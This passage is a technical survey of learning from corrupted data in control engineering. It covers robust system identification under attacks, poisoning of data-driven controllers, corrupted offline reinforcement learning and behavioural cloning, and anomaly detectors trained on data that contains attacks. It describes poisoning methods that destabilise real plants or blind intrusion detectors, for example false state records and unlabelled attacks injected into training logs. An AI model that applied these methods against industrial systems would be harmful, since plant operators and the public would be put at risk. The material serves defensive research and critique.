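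xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + wₜ,  yₜ = xₜ + θₜ,

where x may now be a list of several state variables and A is the matrix the learner wants. As with the innovation and additive outliers described earlier, w changes the plant and θ changes only the record, so only θ is corruption of the data. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi divide earlier research in the same way, into work on unusual disturbances and work on corrupted states.

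A large deviation in a plant's true state helps identify the model, but a false reading of the same size can distort it. If an attacker pushes a plant with one state variable to 50 and the next reading is 45 plus a little noise, that pair of readings is strong evidence for a coefficient of 0.9. If the sensor falsely reads 50 and then correctly reads 1, the pair has just as much weight in least squares but points to a coefficient near zero.

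### Attacks that push the plant

Kim and Lavaei (2024), in *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances*, study attacks that enter through the disturbance w while every state is recorded correctly. Their estimator minimises the sum of absolute errors (the l1 norm) instead of the sum of squared errors. They prove that it recovers the system matrix A exactly after a finite time if the probability of an attack at each step is below one half, whatever the attacks' size or direction.

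In the simplest case, with one state variable, the true coefficient fits every unattacked step perfectly because the model has no disturbance at those steps. Moving the estimate away from the truth by Δ adds |Δ xₜ| to the error at each unattacked step and reduces the error by at most |Δ xₜ| at each attacked step. No other coefficient can give a lower total error than the true one, as long as the sum of |xₜ| over the unattacked steps is larger than the sum over the attacked steps.

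In one simulation, the attacker added about 300 to each state variable that was positive and about 100 to each one that was negative. The l1 estimator recovered the matrix when up to 47% of steps were attacked and stopped improving at 50%. Least squares never recovered it. According to the theorem, recovery time grows roughly as 1/(p(1 − 2p)²), where p is the attack probability, so recovery takes about 37 times as long at 47% as at 25%.

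If each disturbance is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its size, the limit of one half disappears and recovery is possible for any p below 1. Kim and Lavaei show that without some such restriction, an attacker who acts at every step can prevent recovery. If the true coefficient is between 0 and 1 and the attacker always pushes the plant by 1 against its current sign, the state changes sign at every step and any sensible method will estimate a negative coefficient.

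The guarantee has other conditions that a real log may not meet:

- The plant has to be stable, and there must be no ordinary process noise between attacks.
- The attacks must move the plant in every direction often enough. They are the only source of variation, and a plant that sits at rest fits any matrix.
- The attacker chooses the size of each push, but chance decides when pushes happen. An attacker who strikes only at high load, or for 500 steps in a row, is outside the theorem even if that makes up only 5% of the log.

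### When the log contains only some of the states

In most plants, the sensors don't measure every variable that matters. *System Identification from Partial Observations under Adversarial Attacks* (Kim and Lavaei, 2025) considers attacks that disturb the plant itself, while the sensors accurately record outputs that may reveal only part of its state. The learner estimates how each output responds to the inputs of the current step and the 2k − 1 steps before it, then uses these estimates to build a model with k state variables.

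An attack now affects more than one row, because a push to a hidden state can show up in the outputs for many steps afterwards. The method therefore needs 2k − 1 consecutive steps without an attack more than half of the time. This is the window count again, and it leads to a much lower limit on the attack probability:

p < 1/(4k − 2).

The limit is 5.6% for k = 5 and 2.6% for k = 10, so a plant under attack at 5% of steps meets the condition for the smaller model but not for the larger one.

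The l1 method recovers the response exactly only if the effect of each push disappears completely within 2k − 1 steps. In other stable plants, a small error remains and shrinks exponentially as k grows. A larger k therefore gives a more accurate model, but the method then tolerates fewer attacks. In simulations of a plant with 300 state variables, the l1 method reached zero error when the effects disappeared completely, while the least-squares error stayed above 1,000.

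The theorem also assumes that the engineer feeds random inputs into the plant. Logs of routine operation seldom contain such inputs, because operators try to keep the plant steady.

### Noise and attacks together

The 2024 theorem assumes no noise between attacks, which is its least realistic assumption for an industrial plant. *System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes* (Kim and Lavaei, 2026) removes this assumption. In its model, both noise and attacks affect how the plant's state evolves, and the states are again recorded accurately.

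The first setting is a plant with either noise or attacks, where the learner doesn't know which. The learner uses the Huber estimator, which squares residuals up to a threshold μ and penalises larger ones only in proportion to their size. With noise alone, the estimator's error shrinks as 1/√T for a log of T steps, which is the best possible rate. If there are only attacks, and they occur at fewer than half the steps, the error stays below a bound proportional to μ.

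When noise and attacks occur together, they prove that no method that minimises a single convex loss, including least squares, l1 and Huber, can be sure of converging to the true model. An attacker can always choose pushes that leave some error, even in an endless log. Their solution has two stages:

1. Fit a model with the l1 estimator.
2. Drop the steps with suspiciously large residuals and fit the rest by least squares.

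The remaining error is of order 1/√T, plus a term that grows with the noise level and the number of steps the filter misclassifies. This extra term vanishes when attacks are much larger than the noise, because the filter can then distinguish them from noise. It remains when attacks are about as large as the noise, which is the size a stealthy attacker would prefer.

### The same methods on false readings

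None of these three results covers a faulty sensor, and the one-number plant shows why. The table compares least squares with the l1 estimator when 5% of steps or readings are affected. All values are for long logs with normally distributed noise and no constant term, and any pushes happen at random times.

| What happens in 5% of cases | Least squares | l1 estimator |
|---|---|---|
| A push of ±10 moves the plant, recorded truthfully | 0.90 | 0.90 |
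| A push of +10 moves the plant, recorded truthfully | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| A scattered error of ±10 changes the reading | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| The sensor sticks at +10 in one block | 0.95 | 1.00 |

When the pushes are all in one direction, the l1 estimator removes nearly all of the error that least squares makes. The remaining error of 0.01 comes from the combination of noise and attacks. The two-stage method would remove it, because a push of 10 stands out from noise with a standard deviation of 1. Adding a constant term would also correct least squares in this row, but not if the attacker varied the push with the state of the plant, as in the 2024 simulation.

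For the stuck sensor, the l1 estimator does worse than least squares. Its estimate is exactly 1, which describes a plant that never returns to normal, even though the share of false readings is far below one half. The two-stage method doesn't help, because with a coefficient of 1 the stuck readings have zero residuals. The filter therefore keeps all of them, and the second-stage estimate goes back to about 0.95.

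Even without noise, the l1 method can still fail on false readings, because it weights each pair by the size of its starting value. If healthy readings are about 2 in size on average, a sensor stuck at 40 for 5% of the log outweighs the other 95%. The limit of one half applies to attacks of any size on the plant's motion, but the tolerable share of false readings depends on how large they are.

### Methods built for false readings

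Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi address corruption of the readings themselves. The plant moves normally, and at s of the T recorded time steps the state in the log is false by any amount. Because a false state spoils the step into it and the step out of it, their basic method looks for the matrix A and the s time steps to discard that minimise

Σ zₜzₜ₊₁ ‖yₜ₊₁ − A yₜ‖²,

where zₜ is 0 for a discarded time step and 1 for a kept one. A pair counts only if both of its readings survive. Trying every possible set of s steps would take far too long, so the software approximates the search. It fits a matrix to all the data, finds the steps that fit it worst, fits again without them and repeats. The user has to know s in advance, which is awkward for a log whose faults nobody has counted.

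The tests used simulated plants with 50 state variables and logs of up to 800 steps, with up to 10% of the steps false. Most versions were much more accurate than least squares, both when the errors were large and scattered and when they came in blocks of five. The best version depended on the pattern. At 10% contamination, one approximation did best on scattered errors and another on blocks.

Every method, including least squares, performed well when the signs of randomly chosen states were reversed instead. The short logs may make least squares look better than it is. In the one-number plant, reversing the sign of 5% of readings gives an estimate of 0.9 × 0.9², or 0.73, and a longer log makes this estimate more precise without correcting it. With 50 variables and 800 steps, ordinary sampling error could hide a bias of this size.

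Their theorem covers a related method, which estimates the errors along with the matrix and penalises the learner for assuming too many of them. For a matrix with k nonzero entries and n state variables, the squared error is at most of order

k/T + n s/T,

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the plant's stability. The first term shrinks as the log grows. The second doesn't if a fixed share of the time steps is false, so the theorem doesn't promise exact recovery. It also assumes that the choice of false time steps has nothing to do with the data, which rules out saturation and their own experiment with the largest states.

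The theorem applies only to very small contamination fractions. Its condition on the length of the log requires s/T, the fraction of false time steps, to be below 1/k². With k = 150 nonzero entries, as in the experiments, that allows fewer than one false time step in 22,500. The proof therefore doesn't explain the good simulation results at 1% to 10% contamination. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi attribute the k² to their method of proof, so a better proof may raise the limit.

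### Whole trajectories

Kanakeri and Mitra (2025), in *Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise*, consider a learner with many separate recordings of the same plant, each starting from rest. An adversary may change a fraction η of the recorded trajectories in any way. Unlike the l1 results, this analysis covers false readings, because the proof doesn't depend on how a trajectory was corrupted. The plant's ordinary noise still affects its motion.

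One method divides the trajectories into groups, fits a matrix to each group by least squares and takes a kind of median of the results. If 10 of 1,000 trajectories are corrupted and the method makes 40 groups of 25, the corrupted trajectories can spoil at most 10 groups, and the other 30 keep the median near the true matrix.

The error bound consists of the usual term, which shrinks as 1/√N for N trajectories, plus a term of order √η, where η is the share of bad trajectories. The square root arises because the number of groups has to grow in proportion to the number of bad trajectories. Each group can therefore hold only about 1/η trajectories, and the error of a least-squares fit falls with the square root of the group's size. The added term is twice as large at η = 4% as at 1%, and collecting more trajectories doesn't reduce it if η stays the same.

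The theorem's limit on η is also well below one half, because each group needs enough trajectories for a sound fit. The limit falls at least as fast as 1/(2d²) for a plant with d state variables. Ignoring an unspecified constant, the limit is at most 2% for a plant with five state variables.

The unit of contamination also matters here because the method uses only the last two readings of each trajectory. If 5% of time steps are wrong at random, practically every trajectory of 1,000 steps contains an error, but only about 10% have one in the last two readings.

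Kanakeri and Mitra's setting resembles a factory that makes a product in batches, or repeated test drives from a standstill. A plant's data historian usually holds one long recording of a process that never returns to rest, and they leave this single-trajectory case open. Even with many trajectories, the method depends on most of them being sound. If the same miscalibrated gauge recorded every batch, the corrupted fraction η is 100%, and the groups' estimates will agree closely on the wrong model, so taking their median will not correct the error.

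## Controllers learned from corrupted data

An engineer can check a fitted model of the plant before building a controller from it. Direct data-driven control, behavioural cloning and many forms of offline reinforcement learning produce a controller without first fitting such a model, so errors in the log can pass directly into the commands sent to the plant.

### Computing a controller from recorded steps

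Suppose a plant's deviation from its normal level grows by 20% at every step unless a controller acts:

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2 xₜ + uₜ

The learner doesn't know this equation and has a log of only two steps.

| Step | State before | Input | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −1 | 0.44 |

In a linear plant, any weighted sum of recorded steps is also a step the plant could make. Adding −0.2 times step 1 to step 2 gives a step that starts at 1, uses an input of −1 and ends at 0.2. The controller u = −x would therefore shrink every deviation to a fifth of its size, and the learner has found it without estimating the plant's equation.

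With more variables, the software puts the recorded states in a matrix X, the inputs in U and the states one step later in X⁺. It then looks for a matrix of weights W such that

XW = I, K = UW,

where I is the identity matrix and the controller is u = Kx. The matrix X⁺W describes how the plant will behave under this controller, so the software chooses a W for which deviations die out. This requires persistent excitation. If the input had always been the same multiple of the state, the recorded steps would contain no information about any other way of controlling the plant.

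Now suppose the last reading in the log is false. The learner still wants a controller that takes the plant from 1 to 0.2.

| Last reading in the log | Controller | Next state according to the data | True next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (correct) | u = −x | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.94 | u = −2x | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 1.04 | u = −2.5x | 0.2 | −1.3 |

In the last row, each deviation is followed by one that is 30% larger and has the opposite sign, so the controller makes the plant unstable. Nothing in the calculation indicates a problem, because the false data fit the planned behaviour perfectly.

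An engineer who estimated a model from the same log would have found that one unit of input moves the plant by 0.4 units instead of 1, and could have compared this with the valve's datasheet. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the modelling stage as a natural point to look for such inconsistencies. Engineers who use the direct method can still estimate a model from X, U and X⁺ as a check. A longer log also helps, because a single false reading has less influence and may conflict with the other steps.

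### Small changes to the record

*Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) tested how much damage an attacker could do with small changes to logged data. The attacker has the data and knows how the learner will use them, but doesn't know the plant.

Most of their tests use virtual reference feedback tuning, a direct method. The engineer first specifies how the controlled plant should respond to a change in set point. From the recorded output, the software works out which set points would have produced that output if the plant responded as desired. The difference between these set points and the output is the error an ideal controller would have received. Least squares then finds the controller that comes closest to turning this error into the recorded input.

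The plant was a simulated flexible transmission, a standard test problem in control. The controller had six adjustable parameters and was fitted to 512 samples, logged with either a short pulse or a random signal as the input. The attacker tried to make the fitted controller match the clean data as badly as possible. The table shows how often the resulting control loop was unstable in 512 simulations. The percentages in the first two columns are upper limits on the size of the changes relative to that of the signal.

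| Change to recorded inputs | Change to recorded outputs | Unstable, pulse input | Unstable, random input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 13.9% | 34.4% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.8% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 1% | 47.1% | 0% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 1.6% | 88.9% |

Random noise of up to 20% on the inputs did little harm by comparison. The damage therefore came from how the attacker designed the changes, and a test with random errors of the same size would have made the method look safe.

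Changing only the outputs almost never caused instability. Russo and Proutiere say it never did, but their results include one setting where 0.2% of simulations, or one in 512, were unstable. They suggest protecting the integrity of the input data in particular, which is practical because the operator often generates the input and can keep a separate copy.

Larger changes sometimes caused less instability. With the pulse input and 20% changes to the inputs, the share of unstable cases fell from 47.1% to 1.6% as the changes to the outputs grew. The attacker was trying to worsen the fit, and a controller that fits badly can still be stable.

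The results for the random input seem to conflict with the theory in the same paper, which shows that more informative data make the controller's parameters harder to move. Part of the explanation may be that the limits are percentages. A random signal that lasts for the whole experiment has more energy than a short pulse, so the same percentage allows larger absolute changes.

In a second set of simulations, Russo and Proutiere attacked the method that uses the matrices X, U and X⁺, on a model of a chemical reactor with four state variables. They found this method less robust. Smaller changes to each input made the loop unstable with 50 samples than with 15. More data did not help because the attacker could alter every sample and so had more values to change.

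### Attacks on a learner that estimates a model

Estimating a model before computing the controller doesn't prevent poisoning. In the study by King and colleagues, the attacker knows how the learner fits its model and computes the optimal controller, and replaces the recorded states so that the learner arrives at a controller the attacker has chosen.

In a simulated plant with random coefficients, all eight numbers in the learned controller came within 2% of the attacker's target, and the plant took much longer to settle. The other example was a simulated car suspension, whose controller sets a force from four measurements. The attacker's target there was the controller that would suit a much softer spring.

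| Controller | Body position | Body speed | Wheel position | Wheel speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from clean data | −0.31 | −2.57 | 30.52 | 2.21 |
| Attacker's target | −1.74 | −2.53 | 32.10 | 2.26 |
| Learned from poisoned data | −1.70 | −2.62 | 30.80 | 2.25 |

King and colleagues count this as a success with small errors. The response to body position changed almost as intended, but the response to wheel position moved less than a fifth of the way to the target. The car took slightly longer to settle, which would make the ride less comfortable.

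The learner's model also showed signs of the poisoning. In a correct model of the suspension, the wheel's position changes at the wheel's speed, so the coefficient linking them is 1. The clean data gave 1 and the poisoned data gave 1.06, so an engineer who looked at the model could have noticed that the wheel appeared to move 6% faster than its recorded speed. In direct data-driven control, nobody would necessarily have calculated this coefficient.

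The recorded costs could also reveal the attack, because each cost depends on the state and the attacker changes the states but not the costs. King and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the learner already knows the cost formula and doesn't use the recorded costs. But a learner that knew the formula could recalculate the costs from the logged states and inputs and find that they don't match the recorded ones.

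Some controllers keep learning while they run. *Regret Bounds for LQ Adaptive Control Under Database Attacks* (Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort, 2020) considers one that receives correct live measurements but learns from a database in which an attacker has changed the older entries. Feedback could worsen the effects of this attack, because wrong estimates lead to wrong commands, which drive the plant further off course, but it also gives the controller new data that could correct its estimates.

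Regret, the total extra cost compared with the best possible controller, measures the harm. Without an attack, regret grows no faster than the square root of time, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average extra cost per step falls towards zero. In 50 simulations of 8,000 steps each, regret under attack appeared to grow in proportion to time, which would keep that average from falling towards zero.

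Their remedy widens the controller's range of uncertainty to allow for tampering up to a known limit. In simulation, this kept the controller's estimates close to the true values. The theoretical guarantee is less clear. The paper describes the repaired controller's regret as linear in one place and slower than linear in another, but if the tampering stays the same size, its stated bound grows at least as fast as T^1.5 over T steps. The simulation is also a very narrow test, because one unit of control moves the plant by only 0.001 and the best controller does almost nothing.

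A defender can use poisoning too. In *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025), an adversary uses a system's data to try to learn the most damaging attack on it. The defender adds a deceptive input to the system so that the adversary learns a less damaging attack.

### Poisoning that defeats every stabilising controller

The attacks by Russo and Proutiere and by King and colleagues require the attacker to know how the learner computes the controller. Digge and colleagues prove that an attacker does not need this knowledge. They construct a false state record such that any controller that appears to stabilise the plant, judging by that record, makes the real plant unstable.

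A plant with one state variable shows the reason. Suppose a controller multiplies the plant's true deviation by λ at each step, and the false record makes this multiplier look like λ − 2. The learner selects a controller whose apparent multiplier is between −1 and 1, which would make deviations shrink. The true multiplier is then between 1 and 3, so deviations grow. In a plant with several state variables, the same shift applies to all the eigenvalues, each of which is the multiplier for one pattern of movement.

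They also prove that a uniform shift of less than 2 can't guarantee this result, because at least one controller would stabilise both the real and the apparent plant. Such a shift could still cause instability if the learner chose a different controller.

Digge and colleagues write that earlier attacks, including the one by Russo and Proutiere, assume explicit knowledge of the plant. This is inaccurate, since Russo and Proutiere's attacker doesn't know the plant either. The new element is that the attacker needs no knowledge of the method that computes the controller. The attacker still needs a great deal of access, and the proof makes several assumptions:

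- The attacker can read the complete record of inputs and states and replace the whole state record.
- The plant is linear, and its sensors measure every state variable.
- The inputs vary enough, and there is no noise.
- The learner trusts the record and finds a controller that stabilises the apparent plant.

They tested the result in simulation on the same reactor model that Russo and Proutiere used, with 15 samples. The software reported that it had found a stabilising controller, but the reactor diverged under this controller. The attack also worked with moderate measurement noise.

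The paper describes the false record as difficult to detect because it obeys the equations of a possible plant, but the paper's plot shows the false record clearly departing from the true one after a few steps. One pattern of movement in the reactor shrinks to 42% of its size at each step. Shifting its multiplier of 0.42 by −2 gives −1.58, so in the false record the pattern changes sign at every step and grows about a hundredfold in ten steps.

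This would happen in many ordinary plants. If a deviation dies out smoothly, its multiplier is between 0 and 1, and shifting that multiplier by 2 in either direction makes the deviation grow. An operator who had watched a quiet experiment would probably notice if the log showed this growth. The growth doesn't occur if the data come from separate one-step experiments, but each false outcome is still far from the true one relative to the size of the state.

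The theorem implies that checking stability on the recorded data can't protect against an attacker who controls those data. The simulations did not test whether someone who knows the plant would notice the tampering.

### How policies depend on each column

Behavioural cloning and offline reinforcement learning can use the same log, but they don't use the same columns. Cloning needs only the states and actions. Offline reinforcement learning usually also estimates a value for each state and action, the total reward that is likely to follow. A common way to do this is to train the estimate towards

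r + γV(s′),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ the next state, V the estimated value of that state and γ a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

| False column | Effect on behavioural cloning | Effect on offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| State | Links the action to the wrong situation | Links the action, and its value, to the wrong situation |
| Action | Teaches the wrong action | Credits the outcome to an action the plant never received |
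| Reward | None | Makes actions look better or worse than they were |
| Next state | None | Takes the future value from the wrong state |

Errors in rewards can spread to earlier steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward that is 10 too high raises the estimated value of the state 50 steps earlier by about 6 if the learner follows the recorded path. A false next state has a similar effect, because the learner's estimate then includes the value of a state the plant never reached.

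An error in one column often affects others. In a continuous log, a false next state is also the state in the following row, so it affects behavior cloning too. Software may also calculate the reward from the same reading.

Random errors in recorded actions can partly cancel if they average to zero, but many datasets limit actions to a fixed range, which can bias the average. Suppose actions run from −1 to 1, and someone adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, then sets any value beyond the limits to the nearest limit. A true action of 0.8 will be recorded as 0.57 on average. A policy that learns the average action would act too weakly, however much data it had.

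### Weighted behavioural cloning

Pandian and Baheri propose a way to clone a policy when some trajectories are bad and nobody knows which. Their method requires a small reference set of trajectories that someone has checked, perhaps from the commissioning of the plant or from supervised operation. It has three stages:

1. Train a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability d that a trajectory comes from the reference set and not from the main dataset.
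2. Give each trajectory in the main dataset the weight d/(1 − d), but never less than 0.001 or more than 2.
3. Train the policy on the main dataset, multiplying each trajectory's contribution to the loss by its weight.

With a perfect discriminator, the formula gives the trajectory's probability in clean data divided by its probability in the mixed dataset. A bad trajectory that never occurs in clean data gets the minimum weight. If a fraction α of the dataset is bad and the bad trajectories look nothing like the clean ones, each clean trajectory should get a weight of 1/(1 − α), which makes up for the weight taken from the bad ones.

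They tested four kinds of corruption on the HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d tasks from D4RL, a collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. In each task, a simulated robot learns to move forward, and its total reward is called the return.

- Action corruption adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 times the typical action range.
- State corruption adds random noise with a standard deviation of 5% of each variable's own.
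- Transition corruption shuffles the recorded next states in the later part of a trajectory.
- Reward corruption changes the sign of every positive reward.

The share of corrupted trajectories was 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Each result is the average of five training runs, with 50 test runs in the clean simulator for each setting.

Plain cloning reportedly lost the most from false actions. When every trajectory contained them, its return on HalfCheetah fell to about 2,500, while weighted cloning stayed above 10,000. With false states on Walker2d, plain cloning's return fell from 6,500 to 4,500, while weighted cloning's stayed between 6,000 and 6,500. Plain cloning lost 40–50% of its return when every trajectory had false transitions. Weighted cloning beat the best alternative in 93% of comparisons, although it did 3–7% worse in some cases with few false states.

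### Limits of the theory

The claim in the paper's abstract that its error bounds do not depend on the contamination rate α is true only if the upper limit on the weights is at least 1/(1 − α). The experiments use a limit of 2, which is enough for up to 50% contamination. The table assumes a perfect discriminator and no overlap between clean and bad trajectories, and ignores the tiny effect of the minimum weight. Its last column shows how much the limit on the weights adds to the bound on the policy's excess loss, as a percentage of the largest possible loss.

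| Bad trajectories | Ideal weight for a clean trajectory | Weight used | Added to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 2 | 40% |
| 80% | 5 | 2 | 120% |

At 80% contamination, the bound is higher than the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. Raising the limit C on the weights would fix this term but worsen another, because the effect of discriminator errors is proportional to (1 + C)². At 90% contamination, C would have to be 10, which makes that effect about 13 times larger than at C = 2.

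The method may still work well when 80% of the trajectories are corrupted, although the theory does not cover this case. If every clean trajectory gets a weight of 2 and every corrupted one gets 0.001, the clean data have 99.8% of the total weight. The overall scale of the weights makes little difference to which policy fits best.

At 100% contamination, the dataset has no clean trajectories to favour. The ideal weight, 1/(1 − α), is undefined, and the theory assumes that clean trajectories can occur in the dataset. If all the corrupted trajectories look equally unlike the reference set, they get the same weight and the method becomes plain cloning. According to the paper, the policy doesn't train on the reference set either. It is therefore hard to see how weighted cloning could score four times as high as plain cloning on HalfCheetah when every trajectory has false actions. Differences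 between the corrupted trajectories might help a little, but the paper doesn't explain such a large gap.

### Problems with the reported results

The returns look too high. The experiments use D4RL's "medium" datasets, which record a partly trained policy, and cloning normally produces a policy about as good as the one it copies. D4RL's reference return for a fully trained policy is about 4,600 on Walker2d and 12,100 on HalfCheetah, so a return of 6,500 from plain cloning on Walker2d would beat the fully trained policy. The paper may have used different data or scoring from what it describes, but as they stand, these figures aren't reliable evidence of how well either method performs.

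The effects of false transitions are also puzzling. Plain cloning uses only the state and action in each row, so shuffling a separate column of next states should not affect it, but the paper reports a loss of 40–50%. The shuffling may have changed the states as well, in which case the test would combine two of the four kinds of corruption.

False rewards should not affect plain cloning, apart from random differences between training runs. They could harm weighted cloning, because the discriminator's input is the whole trajectory, including the rewards. It may give a low weight to a good demonstration because of an error in the rewards, which cloning doesn't use. The reported return of 80–90% of the clean result on HalfCheetah and Ant is consistent with this explanation, though the paper doesn't test it.

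Pandian and Baheri use the formula 1 − 0.8α for the share of the clean return that remains after plain cloning at contamination level α. By this formula, the share drops to 50% at a contamination of about 63%, but they write that this happens at about 40%, where the formula gives 68%. At full contamination the formula gives 20%, far below the 69% that remained with false states on Walker2d, so the formula can't serve as a general estimate of how much cloning loses.

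They describe the noise on the states as a simulation of sensor failure. But 5% noise is mild and doesn't resemble the error from a stuck or drifting sensor. For a linear policy with one input, it would weaken the learned response by only 0.25%. Policies with many related inputs can be more sensitive, so this estimate doesn't rule out the reported losses. But a good result on this test is little evidence that the method can handle a sensor that sticks for a week. A slow drift may be harder still, because the discriminator could still classify each trajectory as normal. If the reference set came from the same miscalibrated sensor, the discriminator would learn to treat the error as a sign of clean data.

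The paper omits the most obvious baseline, a policy that simply clones the reference set, which holds 20% of the expert trajectories. At 100% contamination the main dataset is worthless, so an engineer would presumably try cloning the vetted reference set first. The paper also leaves out the closest earlier method, which already used a discriminator to weight demonstrations. The two other methods in the comparison, BCQ and BRAC, were not designed to resist corruption.

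Giving bad trajectories less weight should still help if they are clearly different from the clean ones and a trustworthy reference set exists. But the size of the benefit is uncertain until someone repeats the experiments with consistent returns and adds the missing comparisons.

### Other studies of offline reinforcement learning

Independent work suggests that false states are harder to handle than these results imply. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) reports that even algorithms designed for corrupted data fail when the observations are false or several kinds of corruption occur together. The experiments also use D4RL tasks, with both random and deliberately chosen errors.

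Xu and Chen suspect that training on corrupted data leads to "sharp" solutions, where a small change in the policy's parameters causes a large increase in the loss. They use a training method that looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss. It consistently improved two existing algorithms, one of which, RIQL, was built to resist corruption. Their plots of the reward for nearby parameters also look smoother after this training. The smoother plots fit their explanation but don't prove it, because the method is designed to find smoother solutions whether or not sharpness caused the original failures.

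Unlike weighted cloning, this approach needs no vetted reference set, but it doesn't identify the bad data. If a gauge reads 2 degrees too low throughout the log, a smoother solution will still be for the wrong temperature.

The size of the errors may explain part of the disagreement about false states. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) studies policies that learn first from a fixed dataset and then from new trials. It corrupts a state by adding a random amount to each variable, up to a chosen multiple of that variable's standard deviation. In a small maze experiment, this multiple is 1 and the corruption rate is 0.5. Evenly spread errors of up to one standard deviation are typically about 58% of a standard deviation, more than 11 times the noise in the weighted-cloning tests.

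*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* corrupts single transitions chosen at random, whereas Pandian and Baheri corrupt whole trajectories. If a random half of all transitions are corrupted, a method that gives each trajectory a single weight can't separate the good transitions from the bad ones within it, so it would have to keep or discard them together. For a sensor that fails at random moments, weights for single transitions or short windows might work better.

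### From simulation to physical equipment

None of these studies tested a poisoned controller on physical equipment. Digge and colleagues, like Russo and Proutiere, combined proofs with simulations of linear plants. King and colleagues used a mathematical model of a car suspension. The results for behavioural cloning and offline reinforcement learning come from simulated tasks. Engineers have used virtual reference feedback tuning on real plants, as Russo and Proutiere note, but the poisoning results for it come from simulations.

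On a real plant, the most dramatic attacks may be the easiest to catch. Engineers usually supervise the first trials of a new controller, so they would often notice within minutes if it made the plant unstable, and they could switch back to manual control. The plant also has physical limits that a linear model lacks. A valve can't open beyond 100%, for example, so the plant may swing between two extremes in cases when the simulation would diverge without limit.

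A controller that is only slightly worse could pass the same trial. The suspension with the poisoned controller still settled, but more slowly, and a driver might blame worn dampers. A policy cloned from false actions might also work well in ordinary conditions and respond too weakly only in a rare disturbance, which a short trial would probably not include.

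## Attack detectors trained on data wrongly taken to be normal

Plants usually have few records of attacks, so many of them rely on detectors trained only on data taken to be normal. If that data contains an unlabelled attack, the detector can learn to accept that attack as normal. The harm depends heavily on the method. In one benchmark, adding 1% of attack data to the training set lowered the F1 score of some detectors by more than half and hardly changed the scores of others.

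### What a normal-only detector learns

Normal-only detectors calculate anomaly scores in different ways. Some draw a boundary around the training rows. Others estimate density and give a high score to a row with few similar rows in the training data. Reconstruction methods learn to compress each row into a few numbers and rebuild it, and the score is the error in the rebuilt row.

Suppose a tank's level normally stays between 0.75 and 0.85 metres, but the training log includes a forgotten ten-minute attack that held it at 1.20 metres. At one row a second, the log has 600 rows near 1.20. A detector that draws a boundary around all the training rows will include that level, a nearest-neighbour detector will find hundreds of close neighbours for a new row there, and a flexible reconstruction model will have learned to reproduce such rows. If the same attack happens again, all three detectors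 may give it a low anomaly score.

Detectors trained on data that contains an unnoticed attack may miss similar attacks but still catch a different kind, such as an attack that empties a tank. *IMPACT* (2026) describes an experiment that moved some test anomalies into the training data, at rates of 2% to 10%. Detectors that treated all unlabelled data as normal then tended to miss the test anomalies that resembled the ones in training.

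### Eleven detectors on the SWaT data

In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues compared 11 normal-only detectors on data from SWaT, the water-treatment test plant. They corrupted the training data in three ways:

- Random injection adds randomly chosen attack rows and treats them as normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack rows closest to the average of the clean data.
- Feature noise adds small random errors to existing normal rows.

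The corruption amounted to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set, and each combination was run with three random seeds. The validation and test data stayed clean. A new alarm threshold was chosen for every trained model using labelled attacks in the validation data.

| Detector | Basis of the anomaly score | F1 after clean training | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding a 30-second window with a neural network that has a memory | 0.881 | 0.442 |
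| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Density around the row compared with density around its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based outlier detection (ABOD) | How little the directions from the row to its 10 nearest neighbours vary | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding a single row with a neural network | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| K-nearest neighbours (KNN) | Distance to the fifth-nearest training row | 0.848 | 0.648 |
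| One-class support vector machine (SVM) | Position relative to a smooth boundary around the training rows | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Error in rebuilding the row from the combinations of variables that hold 90% of the variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram-based outlier score (HBOS) | Rarity of each variable's value, judged one variable at a time | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based local outlier factor (CBLOF) | Distance from the large clusters in the training data | 0.754 | 0.182 |
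| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate the row from the others | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant (MCD) | Distance from the centre of the most compact part of the data | 0.726 | 0.126 |

With 1% random injection, F1 fell from 0.876 to 0.398 for LOF, from 0.848 to 0.335 for KNN, from 0.874 to 0.305 for ABOD and from 0.881 to 0.440 for the LSTM autoencoder. In their worst conditions, LOF, KNN and ABOD scored between 0.20 and 0.22. A detector that raised an alarm on every row would score about 0.22, because 12% of the test rows are attacks.

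PCA, the one-class SVM, HBOS and the isolation forest lost at most 0.068 in any condition, but they started from a lower level. When trained on clean data, they missed 29% to 42% of the attack rows, while LOF missed 14%.

Similarity-targeted injection often did less harm than random injection at low budgets, possibly because the attack rows closest to the average, such as those from the first minutes of an attack that takes effect slowly, look normal anyway. LOF, KNN and ABOD still failed as the budget grew. Feature noise had little effect on any detector.

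### Why the detectors differ

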